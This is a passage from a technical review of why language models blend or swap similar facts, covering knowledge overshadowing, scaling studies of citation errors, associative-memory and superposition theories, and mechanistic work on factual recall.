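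Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, define the effect with two kinds of true statement that share some words:

$$Y_a \mid [X_{\text{share}} \odot x_a] \qquad\qquad Y_b \mid [X_{\text{share}} \odot x_b]$$

Here *X*<sub>share</sub> is the shared wording, *x<sub>a</sub>* and *x<sub>b</sub>* are the words that differ, and *Y<sub>a</sub>* and *Y<sub>b</sub>* are the correct continuations. The symbol ⊙ means inserting the differing words into the shared wording. The training data contains *m* statements with *x<sub>a</sub>* and *n* with *x<sub>b</sub>*, where *m* is larger than *n*. Overshadowing occurs when the model produces *Y<sub>a</sub>* from a prompt containing *x<sub>b</sub>*.

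In one of their examples, the shared word is "Happy". "Happy New" should continue with "Year", and "Happy Groundhog" with "Day". An overshadowed model writes "Happy Groundhog Year", which combines parts of two correct phrases into a wrong one. The researchers measure the effect with a relative rate:

$$R = \frac{p(Y_a \mid X_{\text{share}} \odot x_b)}{p(Y_a \mid X_{\text{share}} \odot x_a)}$$

If a model continues "Happy New" with "Year" 90 percent of the time and "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" 45 percent of the time, *R* is 45/90, or 0.5. Dividing by the first percentage corrects for how well the model learned the common phrase.

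Zhang and colleagues describe these errors as amalgamations, but many are closer to whole-item swaps, since only facts the model adds count towards a blend. For example, when they asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper titled "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", it answered "Kaplan". This meant Jared Kaplan, the lead author of a more famous paper on scaling laws, not the Guy Kaplan who led the fine-tuning study. The reference would have been a blend if the model had also given the correct year and publisher for the paper it was asked about.

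### Frequency, length and model size

In the 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of statements in which the common kind outnumbered the rare kind by ratios of 10 to 1 up to 100 to 1. Some sets gave dates or locations for made-up events, and others consisted of random tokens. The table gives the relative rate of overshadowing for two of the models.

| Task | Model | 10:1 | 100:1 |
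|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Pythia-410M | 16.5% | 26.3% |
| Dates | Llama-2-7B | 45.7% | 70.5% |
| Locations | Pythia-410M | 30.4% | 60.0% |
| Locations | Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | 74.4% |
| Random tokens | Pythia-410M | 57.4% | 92.4% |
| Random tokens | Llama-2-7B | 78.5% | 100.0% |

The rate also rises when the shared wording is long compared with the words that differ. The 2025 paper measures this as the relative length *L*:

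$$L = \frac{\text{len}(X_{\text{share}}) + \text{len}(x_b)}{\text{len}(x_b)}$$

A variant of Schrödinger's thought experiment illustrates the effect. In the original, a cat sealed in a box may or may not survive. The researchers instead told GPT-4o that the cat was dead before it went in, and asked for the chance of finding it alive. GPT-4o correctly answered 0 percent to a short version of the question. When a longer description of the apparatus surrounded the words "a dead cat", it answered 50 percent, the usual answer for a cat that was alive at the start.

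Zhang and colleagues found that the rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each factor. For the imbalance *P* = *m*/*n*, the formula is

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

where α and *P<sub>c</sub>* are constants fitted to the data. Relative length and model size have formulas of the same form. Each doubling of the imbalance therefore adds about the same number of points. Lines fitted to models trained on random tokens predicted the rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average relative error of 8 percent. The line cannot continue indefinitely, however, since Llama-2's rate had already reached 100 percent in the table above.

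The evidence on model size is weaker. The researchers argue that larger models are better at generalising from common patterns, and therefore more likely to apply them where they do not belong. But in the 2024 tests with random tokens, the average rate in the Pythia family rose only from 77.3 percent with 160 million parameters to 82.1 percent with 2.8 billion. At an imbalance of 100 to 1, the smallest Pythia model had a higher rate than the largest, 95.8 against 92.7 percent. Llama-2-7B averaged 90.3 percent, but it differs from Pythia in its original training as well as its size.

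### Borrowed answers and common answers

Some of these errors may not come from confusing similar facts. One training set for the location task contains five unrelated statements, including one about a composer learning jazz and one about a geographical survey, all with the answer "Dubai". A sixth, about a company moving its headquarters, has the answer "Istanbul". A model that answers "Dubai" to the sixth question may not have mixed up two events, since the researchers note that it tends to give the most common location whatever the event. Asking about an event that appears nowhere in the training data would be a useful control. If the model answered "Dubai" just as often, it would be falling back on the most common answer.

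The model may also have failed to learn the rare fact at all, in which case the common answer is a sensible guess. A correction method from the 2025 paper provides some evidence against this. It relies on the fact that if the model is ignoring a word, removing that word barely changes its predictions. The method masks each word of the prompt in turn to find one that the model seems to ignore. It then compares the probability of each possible next token *y* under the full prompt *X* and the masked prompt *X′*:

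$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

Suppose a model gives "Year" a probability of 0.5 and "Day" 0.4 after "Happy Groundhog". With "Groundhog" masked, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01. "Year" then scores log(0.5/0.9), or about −0.6 with natural logarithms, and "Day" scores log(0.4/0.01), or about 3.7, so the method chooses "Day". To avoid promoting nonsense, it considers only tokens that were reasonably likely to begin with. It has a separate rule for tokens that are likely only under the full prompt.

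This method raised Llama-2-7B's share of correct answers from 20.8 to 46.8 percent on the random-token task and from 41.4 to 65.0 percent on the date task. The answers in the training data were assigned at random, so the model could not have worked them out and must have stored at least some of the rare facts that it had failed to give. But more than half of its answers on the random-token task were still wrong, and those facts may never have been stored. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) analyzes competing pathways through the network's attention component to look for the cause of these errors.

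The same comparison can serve as a warning before the model answers. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that such warnings had F1 scores of 42 to 84 percent. The F1 score combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were right, and a high score is easier to reach when errors are common. Llama-2-7B was wrong on 81 percent of the random-token prompts on average. If the warnings were tested on prompts with that error rate, flagging every prompt would have scored about 90 percent. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that a revised version predicted errors with an accuracy of 18 to 53 percent, while asking the model beforehand whether it was confident achieved at most about 5 percent.

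### Larger models and better-known topics

If interference and rarity cause many factual errors, larger models and more training text should both reduce them. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictable Confabulations* by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "energy" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". An automated service, SourceVerify, checked each reference against public indexes. Smith co-founded the service, but the other four authors tested it against human judgements and found that it never passed an invented reference as real.

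The researchers scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models that use all their parameters on every token, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

where *P* is now the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. By this formula, a tenfold increase in model size helps about as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the literature on a topic. Size and topic together explain 60 percent of the variation. Training clearly matters too, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B, with reasoning switched off, only 0.05.

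Increasing model size helps least on topics with few published works. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout, a topic with 32 known works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on that topic, roughly thirty times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has, though their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the models tested, and letting a model search for papers would cost far less than training one that large.

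Partly correct references became rarer with scale but did not disappear. With Llama 3.1 8B, the service fully verified 30 percent of references and could not verify 42 percent, leaving 28 percent in between. With the 405-billion-parameter version, this middle group fell to 15 percent of all references but rose from 40 to 54 percent of those not fully verified. Smith and colleagues take the middle group as a sign that models recall real papers but corrupt some of the details. Blends could make up a growing share of the remaining errors. But the researchers did not trace the wrong details to other papers, and the group also includes doubtful references that needed a human check, most of which turned out not to be clearly real.

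The weakest models produced errors that look more like stock answers than mixtures. Eight of the nine references that Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used "Smith" as a first author in all 24 topics.

The findings that larger models recall more and that they overshadow more are compatible, because the two studies measured different things. Smith and colleagues counted every kind of error, while Zhang and colleagues held the imbalance between two facts constant and counted only wrong answers that matched the more common fact. A larger model could make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them could be answers to a similar, more common fact. Nobody seems to have measured both in the same models.

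Newer training methods do not seem to substitute for model size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of size, and newer models did not recall significantly more than older ones of the same size. However, Li removed questions about researchers whose names were likely to be shared, so the test provides little evidence about whether scale prevents confusion between namesakes.

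Frequency is not always a good predictor either. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on matching medical terms to numerical codes. How often a concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries had almost no correlation with how often the models invented a code for it (r = −0.04). This may be because doctors write the names of conditions far more often than the codes, so a model may have learned a lot about a common disease without learning its code.

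Smith and colleagues' prompt required ten references and forbade any comment, which discouraged models from leaving out references they could not recall. The models supplied 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested. The only outright refusal came from GPT-5 Nano, on biometric voter registration.

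## Theories of why similar memories interfere

When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model about invented places, its knowledge of real cities degraded most when its internal representations (keys) of the new names were similar to those of the old ones. They explain this by treating the model as an associative memory, an idea from the 1970s in which all facts are stored in the same grid of numbers. With extra assumptions, the same idea can explain why a model might attribute one person's birth year to another, but other theories predict different errors.

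### Facts stored as a sum

In an associative memory, each subject has a key *k* and each answer has a vector *u*, both of which are lists of numbers. To store "Milan is in Italy", the memory multiplies every number in Italy's vector by every number in Milan's key, which produces a matrix. It then adds up the matrices for all its facts:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^{\top}$$

Here *f(x)* is the stored answer for subject *x*. To recall a fact, the memory multiplies *W* by the subject's key, compares the result with each answer vector and returns the answer with the highest score:

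$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

Suppose *W* holds only two facts, that Milan is in Italy and that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every vector have length 1 and let the two answer vectors be at right angles. A query for Milan then gives

$$W k_{\text{Milan}} = u_{\text{Italy}} + \rho\, u_{\text{Greece}}$$

where ρ is the key overlap between the two cities. Italy scores 1 and Greece scores ρ, so a query for one city also returns its neighbour's answer, in proportion to how similar the keys are. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, call the first term the signal and the second the interference. With more facts in the memory, each one adds its own interference term.

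Zahn and colleagues studied systems that add new facts in this way while they are running. Accuracy collapsed after as few as five facts when the average similarity between keys was above 0.6, and after about 20 to 75 when similarity was moderate. The researchers say their claim does not cover the trained weights of language models, which store far more facts than that.

### How learning one fact shifts another

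Fine-tuning adds new facts to the same store. If a new fact has subject *j* and answer *a*, Kaplan and colleagues show that one small training step changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

$$\delta_y(h) = \eta \; u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar{u}) \; \rho_{jh}$$

where η is the learning rate, *ū* is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current predictions for the new subject, and ρ<sub>jh</sub> is the key overlap. The old subject matters only through that overlap. Suppose the model gives Greece a probability of 0.1 for Bergadena, and η is 0.1. With answer vectors at right angles, one step raises Greece's score by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.09, for Bergadena itself. If Milan's key overlap with Bergadena is 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.063. The pushes fade as the model learns the new fact and the probability approaches 1.

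Over many new facts, the change has two parts. One is a pull towards the new facts' own answers, which stays within a fixed limit however many facts the model learns. The other is a random fluctuation, which arises because real answer vectors are not exactly at right angles. It grows with the number of facts, and Kaplan and colleagues use it to estimate the chance of losing an old one:

$$\Pr[\text{lose } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j \rho_{jh}^2$$

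Here *m<sub>h</sub>* is the right answer's lead before fine-tuning, *d* is the length of the vectors, and *g* is a decreasing function.

Only the pull explains why a model borrows a detail from a similar memory, because it moves Milan towards Greece in particular, while the fluctuation can raise the score of any answer. The theory attributes the growing damage mainly to the fluctuation, which does not necessarily replace an old answer with a neighbour's.

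The formula also fits the experiments less well than it first appears to. A million identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45 give an *S* of at least 200,000, while 10,000 city-like names cannot give more than 10,000. The identifiers should have done more damage, but they lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, while the city-like names lowered it by 10. Perhaps all of a model's hidden states share a large common component, which would make the identifiers look more similar to cities than they effectively are. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative and use it to predict only the order of the losses. The account also assumes that keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, although they measured some drift, and that every new fact has a different answer, although their invented places shared a limited set of countries.

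### A worked example

The theory can give a rough estimate of how often a model would blend two people. Suppose a memory holds five facts about each of the two fictional Anna Bergs, the chemist and the painter: birthplace, birth year, university, employer and prize. The two women have no answer in common, and their key overlap is 0.7. When a user asks for the chemist's birthplace, her own answer scores 1 and the painter's scores 0.7, so the right answer leads by 0.3.

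Overlap alone causes no error here, since the chemist's answer still wins. But it shrinks that answer's lead, so less noise is needed to change the result. The noise could come from other stored facts or from the wording of the question. The painter's answer wins when the noise is below −0.3. If the noise on the lead follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25, that threshold is 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the painter's answer wins 11.5 percent of the time.

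If the five fields fail independently, the probability that all five are right is 0.885<sup>5</sup>, or 54 percent. The probability that all five are wrong, a whole-item swap, is 0.115<sup>5</sup>, or 0.002 percent. The remaining 46 percent of records would be blends.

| Key overlap | Lead | One field fails | All five right | Blend | Whole-item swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.07% | 99.7% | 0.3% | Almost never |
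| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 89% | 11% | Almost never |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 11.5% | 54% | 46% | 0.002% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 34% | 12% | 87% | 0.5% |

At an overlap of 0.7, about three-quarters of the blends contain only one borrowed field.

These figures depend mostly on the assumption that noise affects each field independently. If the same noise affected all five fields at once, 11.5 percent of the records would be whole-item swaps and none would be blends. Real models probably fall between these two cases. An unclear question could make the chemist's hidden state more similar to the painter's, which would affect every field. A model that has already written "Lund" also uses that word as input when it generates the birth year, which may make the painter's year more likely too. Researchers could test for independence by asking for each field in a separate conversation and checking whether the errors cluster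 on the same people.

The example also assumes that the painter is the only rival, that the noise is equally large at every overlap and that the memory stores facts by simple addition. Training can do better than addition. For two subjects with answers *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, this matrix cancels the interference completely:

$$W = \frac{(u_1 - \rho u_2)\,k_1^{\top} + (u_2 - \rho u_1)\,k_2^{\top}}{1-\rho^2}$$

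Each key now returns only its own answer, and the lead rises from 1 − ρ to 1. But the correction multiplies any noise in the query by the same factor, 1/(1 − ρ). At an overlap of 0.7, the lead grows from 0.3 to 1 and noise from the query grows from 0.25 to 0.83, so the field still fails 11.5 percent of the time. Training can cancel noise from other stored facts while there is room, but it cannot make up for an imprecise representation of the subject.

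A memory that always returns the top answer cannot omit a detail. Suppose it left a field blank whenever the top two scores were less than 0.25 apart. At an overlap of 0.7, each field would then be right 58 percent of the time, blank 41 percent and wrong 1.4 percent. The share of records with a borrowed field would fall from 46 percent to about 7 percent, but the memory would withhold three correct answers for every error it avoided. Models are usually graded in a way that would still give a higher score to the version that always answers.

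### Spurious attractors and emergent memories

Niimi compared GPT-4.1's blended citation of Ian Goodfellow's papers to the "spurious attractors" of older memory networks. The classic example is the Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982. It stores patterns of +1s and −1s by the same kind of addition, except that each pattern is both key and answer. Given a damaged pattern, the network updates its elements until they stop changing. Each stored pattern pushes the elements towards its own values, and pushes harder the better it matches the current state. An attractor is a state where the updates stop and to which nearby states lead.

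A spurious attractor is a stable state of the network that doesn't match any stored pattern. One kind forms when each element takes the value it has in most of the stored patterns. For example, if three patterns begin (+1, +1, −1), (+1, −1, +1) and (−1, +1, +1), their majority begins (+1, +1, +1). In a large network with three random patterns, the majority matches each pattern on about three-quarters of the elements. The three patterns therefore influence each element equally, so every element keeps its majority value and the network stays in that state. The result closely resembles a blend because it combines elements from stored patterns into a whole that was never stored.

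*Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (Hoover, Shi and colleagues, 2025) associates spurious memories in classical networks with storing too many patterns. The limit is about 0.14 patterns per neuron, or 140 patterns for a network of 1,000 neurons. The majority vote shows that mixtures can also occur well below this limit.

Hoover and colleagues designed a memory that creates new attractors while keeping all the old ones. The memory moves downhill on an energy function:

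$$E(x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\varepsilon + \sum_{\mu} \max\big(0,\; 1 - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert x - \xi_\mu\rVert^2\big)\Big)$$

The ξ<sub>μ</sub> are the stored patterns, and ε is a tiny constant. Each pattern affects only points within a distance of √(2/β). The lowest point in a region affected by just one pattern is the pattern itself. Where several patterns overlap, there can be another low point at their average, which the researchers call an "emergent memory".

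For example, two patterns might lie on a line at 0 and 3, each affecting points within a distance of 2. Only the first pattern affects the point 0 and only the second affects the point 3, so both remain attractors. Both patterns affect the points between 1 and 2, which creates a third attractor at 1.5. A query that starts at 1.2 ends at 1.5 instead of at either stored pattern. The third attractor would not exist if the distance were below 1.5, and it would be the only one left if the distance were above 3.

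Hoover and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, stored patterns and emergent memories are both retrievable. When they stored 40 encoded photographs, the memory could recall all of them and also produced new images, which looked plausible but were often blurry. They connect this work to language models only by analogy, in an appendix where they compare an emergent memory to a hallucination by a model that can state the correct fact in other settings.

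Extending the analogy to blends has two problems. First, the researchers also prove that the more common exponential energy, whose update has the same form as attention in a language model, cannot create new attractors while preserving the originals exactly. Second, averaging two records can produce values that appear in neither. For example, halfway between the two Anna Bergs' birth years, 1901 and 1930, is 1915 or 1916. To produce a blend, a later step would have to turn each part of the averaged record back into a real value separately.

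### Facts inside the subject's vector

An associative memory keeps facts in a shared store and uses the subject's key to look them up. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose that the subject's own vector can contain the facts about that subject. In their simplest construction, the chemist's vector has one block for her birthplace, one for her employer and so on. The feed-forward layer then only has to select the block that the question is about, and doesn't need to store any facts.

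The researchers prove that this works for *N* subjects with *R* facts each if the vectors contain 6*R* log<sub>2</sub> *N* + 1 numbers. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds only 6*R* numbers to each vector. For 4,096 subjects with 16 facts each, the theorem requires 1,153 numbers, although they trained small models that worked with 128.

The trained models seem to work roughly this way. In one test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the feed-forward layer and wrote a new set of random facts directly into the subjects' vectors. Models with enough capacity answered many questions about the new facts without further training, which they could not have done if the feed-forward layer had memorised the old facts.

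The researchers then made the vectors too short to hold everything and classified the errors. The last two columns below give shares of all errors.

| Numbers in each subject's vector | Accuracy | Another fact about the same subject | The right kind of fact about a nearby subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% |
| 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% |
| 256, random and fixed | 55% | 39% | 0.5% |
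| Expected by chance | | 0.37% | 0.24% |

Most errors mixed up two facts about the same person, such as giving the city where a chemist worked when asked where she was born. This counts against the simple view that errors come mainly from similar subjects. Errors involving subjects with nearby vectors were still about ten times as common as chance would predict, but only when the model could learn its own subject vectors.

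However, neighbours have little opportunity to interfere in the toy model. Its facts are random, and each subject is a single token, so no two subjects share a surname or a profession. It also has no types of fact, so any answer can fit any question. A real model is unlikely to name an employer when asked for a birth year, so it would avoid many of the errors that dominate the table, though it could still confuse a place of birth with a place of death. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test whether pretrained language models make the same pattern of errors.

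Part of the theory may apply to language models. On facts that three open models knew, a linear probe identified the first token of the answer from the subject's hidden state 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always choosing the most common answer. The facts were therefore partly readable from the subject's hidden state, but this does not show that the models select among them as the toy model does.

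If they do, high key overlap may be less harmful than the associative-memory account implies. Two chemists from Oslo would have similar vectors because they share facts, and copying a shared fact from one to the other does no harm. The facts they don't share would be stored in the parts of the vectors that differ.

### Errors as the cost of compact storage

Another theory explains false answers without assuming that the facts resemble each other. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) consider a model that must pick out true statements from a far larger number of plausible ones. The facts are random, like phone numbers, so the model cannot work them out and has to memorise them in limited space.

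For each statement, the model gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is true. Guo and Li score the confidences with log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and prove what the most economical solution looks like. The model gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most false statements a confidence of zero, but gives a fraction *q* of them exactly the same confidence as the facts. The space needed is

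$$\text{bits per fact} = \log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

With 10 bits per fact, the model accepts one in 1,024 false statements. There are 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers, so a model that had memorised 10,000 of them using 10 bits for each would also accept nearly 10 billion wrong ones.

Guo and Li tested the prediction by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). The results came within 14 to 22 percent of the theoretical minimum for the error rates they observed. Small networks trained from scratch on random strings also assigned some false strings the same high confidence as true ones.

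This solution undermines the rule of leaving a field blank when the top answers are close. The accepted false statements have the same confidence as the facts, so any threshold that removes the false statements also removes the facts. A model could avoid many of these errors only by storing its knowledge differently. Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions implies that, with the same 10 bits per fact, a memory designed to reject half of all true facts could reduce false acceptances from one in 1,024 to about one in 4 million. The theorem therefore allows a model to avoid confident errors, but only if it uses more space or gives up some correct answers.

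The theory does not predict which false statements the model accepts, because the proof treats them all alike. Under the theory, the model is no more likely to accept "Anna Berg the chemist was born in Oslo in 1930", which uses the painter's birth year, than the same sentence with a year that belongs to neither woman. A model could perhaps save space by remembering which names, places and years exist but not how they go together. It would then accept blends in particular, but Guo and Li do not show that models do this. Their theorem can explain why a wrong answer looks as certain as a right one, but not why its parts come from a similar memory.

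### Superposition

The associative-memory account depends on overlapping keys. One reason keys might overlap is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons or numbers in its hidden state. The essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts, including "dog", "heart" and "apple", each as a different combination of the neurons' activity. Representing "dog" and "heart" at the same time might produce activity that the network treats as "apple".

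Five concepts placed at equal angles around a circle, 72 degrees apart, show how interference can arise. When two that are not next to each other are active, their sum points exactly at the concept between them. That concept scores 0.62, while the two active concepts score only 0.19 each. This interference is much weaker with thousands of dimensions and only a few active concepts.

Many researchers thought superposition was why single neurons respond to unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". If models do pack unrelated concepts together, interference could link facts that have nothing obvious in common.

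Recent work suggests that neurons are less mixed than this. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the best-known evidence, the confusing neurons in that image network. Cammarata attributes them to problems with the network's architecture and to weak research tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the wider argument a working hypothesis, and estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in language models have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately.

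In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, so it looks like a mixture only when judged by what activates it. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features that researchers train to untangle them.

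Models may still use enough neurons at once for similar memories to interfere. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested one Qwen model by keeping only the most active neurons for each token. Keeping about 8 percent of the neurons in the parts they tested raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the increase in loss within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold.

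Even if every neuron responded to only one feature, the hidden state could still contain superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, and each adds its own vector to a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 of those vectors can be at right angles to one another, so many must overlap at least slightly.

The new evidence mainly weakens the idea that unrelated facts interfere because a model has packed them into the same neurons, and does much less to rule out interference between related facts. A neuron that represents only chemists would be active for every chemist, and might help the model recall several of their biographies. However, Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represent related concepts. One shared neuron is therefore unlikely to cause a blend on its own,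 but a model could still have trouble distinguishing two people who activate many of the same neurons.

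## How models recall stored facts, and where recall mixes them

Theories of memory can explain why a model might confuse two similar people, but not where in the network this happens. To find out, interpretability researchers trace how a model recalls individual facts, using prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of".

### From a name to an answer

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) credits the standard account of recall to several teams working in 2022 and 2023. In 2022, Meng and colleagues found that early feed-forward layers look up facts about the subject and add them to the hidden state at the last token of its name. When "in the country of" comes after "Colosseum" in a prompt, those later words can't influence the lookup, so the hidden state at "Colosseum" collects facts of many kinds, including that the building is in Rome and in Italy.

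Geva and colleagues described the remaining steps in 2023. Information about the requested relation, here "in the country of", moves to the final token of the prompt. Attention in later layers then extracts the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state and copies it to the final token, where the model produces its answer. The same year, Hernandez and colleagues showed that a simple linear calculation can read such facts from the subject's hidden state.

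Mixing could happen at either stage. If the names of the two fictional Anna Bergs, the chemist (Oslo, 1901) and the painter (Lund, 1930), have high key overlap, the early layers might add some of the painter's facts to the chemist's hidden state. Even if the early layers add none of the painter's facts, later attention might extract the wrong fact about the chemist, such as the city where she worked.

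Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that a successful edit at one layer is not a reliable sign that the model stores the fact in that layer. Meng's team had changed what a model recalled by editing the layers it had identified, which had seemed to confirm that those layers stored the facts. Chughtai and colleagues then found that the last step of recall is much less selective than Geva's team had suggested.

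### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. A hidden state is a running total, and a nearly linear step converts the final total into a score for each possible next token. The researchers could therefore calculate how much each component raised the score of each candidate answer. They did this for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention component, and split each head's contribution into the part that came from the subject's tokens and the part that came from the relation's.

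| Component | Where its information comes from | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "The Colosseum" | Facts about the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome |
| Relation heads | "is in the country of" | Many countries, whatever the subject |
| Mixed heads | Both | Many countries, but Italy more than most |
| Feed-forward layers at the final token | Probably the relation | Many countries, without favouring the right one |

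Most of these components could not answer the question alone. Italy gets the highest score because both the subject and the relation promote it. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to a test for divisibility by 6. The test gives a number one point if it is divisible by 2 and one point if it is divisible by 3, then subtracts 1.5. Only multiples of 6 end up above zero, although neither check alone can identify them.

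Subject heads promote the same facts whatever the question. One of them still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This normally causes no error, because nothing in the relation promotes sports.

The same arithmetic could lead a model to output a neighbour's attribute. Suppose the prompt is "The chemist Anna Berg was born in the city of", and the overlap between the two women makes the subject heads promote Lund 0.7 times as strongly as Oslo. The scores below are invented.

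| Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Lund | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Paris | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Chemistry | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Lund has the highest total although it comes first in neither column. Oslo scores 0.6 more than Lund in the subject column, but Lund scores 0.8 more than Oslo in the relation column. Chughtai and colleagues found that real relation heads also promote some cities more than others, by about the same amount for every subject.

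This would also explain why a model might borrow one detail and not the next. A question about her birth year would involve different preferences, so 1901 could still outrank 1930. The answer would then be "In Lund, in 1901", a blend rather than a whole-item swap.

The example goes beyond the evidence, however. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten dataset, kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens, and did not study confusion between similar subjects. They found similar mechanisms in other models, but early results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. If so, a fixed preference for one city would be less likely to determine a larger model's answer.

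### Features borrowed from irrelevant text

Researchers have found direct evidence of mixing during recall by provoking errors. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed an unrelated statement before a factual question. Llama-3 answered "French" when asked for the original language of *A Secret*, but answered "Japanese" when the prompt first stated that Honda produces the Honda Civic.

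Cheng and colleagues call this class-based misgeneralization. The model combines an abstract class from the question, here "a language", with a feature of something else in the prompt, here Honda's country. The prompt did not contain the word "Japan", so the model must have used its stored knowledge that Honda is Japanese. A stored fact about one item therefore changed an answer about another, but only after the prompt had mentioned both.

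The researchers tested base versions of Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia, which had no chat training. They paired each of about 27,600 questions with some 3,900 irrelevant statements. The questions covered 39 relations, such as a work's language or an island's continent. The statements changed 38.3 percent of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3's answers but lowered its accuracy only from 47.2 to 43.1 percent, because many answers changed from one wrong answer to another.

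The researchers tested whether the changes followed the proposed pattern by examining 500 candidate answers that the irrelevant statement had moved from outside the model's top ten into its top three. Of these, 71 percent belonged to the expected class and used a recognisable feature of the statement. The sample included only candidates that the statement had promoted, and some of them were not the model's final answer, so this figure is not the share of all errors that involve mixing.

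Cheng and colleagues then translated the models' hidden state at each layer into words. In Llama-3, the earlier layers gave "languages" and the later ones gave specific languages such as "English" or "Japanese". The answer suggested by the question competed with the one suggested by the irrelevant statement mainly between layers 17 and 24.

To test whether the statement influenced answers through those layers, the researchers took 1,000 prompts on which it had determined the answer and restricted attention at layers 17 and 24 to the question. In 465 cases, the answer changed to one suggested by the question. The average probability of the borrowed answer fell by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points when they did the same at two random layers. This is good causal evidence that those layers help to carry the borrowed feature. More than half of the answers did not change, so some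 of the information probably takes other routes.

The reverse test gave a less clear result. On 1,000 prompts where the question had determined the answer, the researchers limited attention to the irrelevant statement. This changed 225 answers, and the probability of the original answer fell by 8.4 points, not much more than the 5.7 points for random layers.

Model size made little difference. The leading answer came from the irrelevant statement in about 24 percent of cases for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 and about 25 percent for the 8-billion version.

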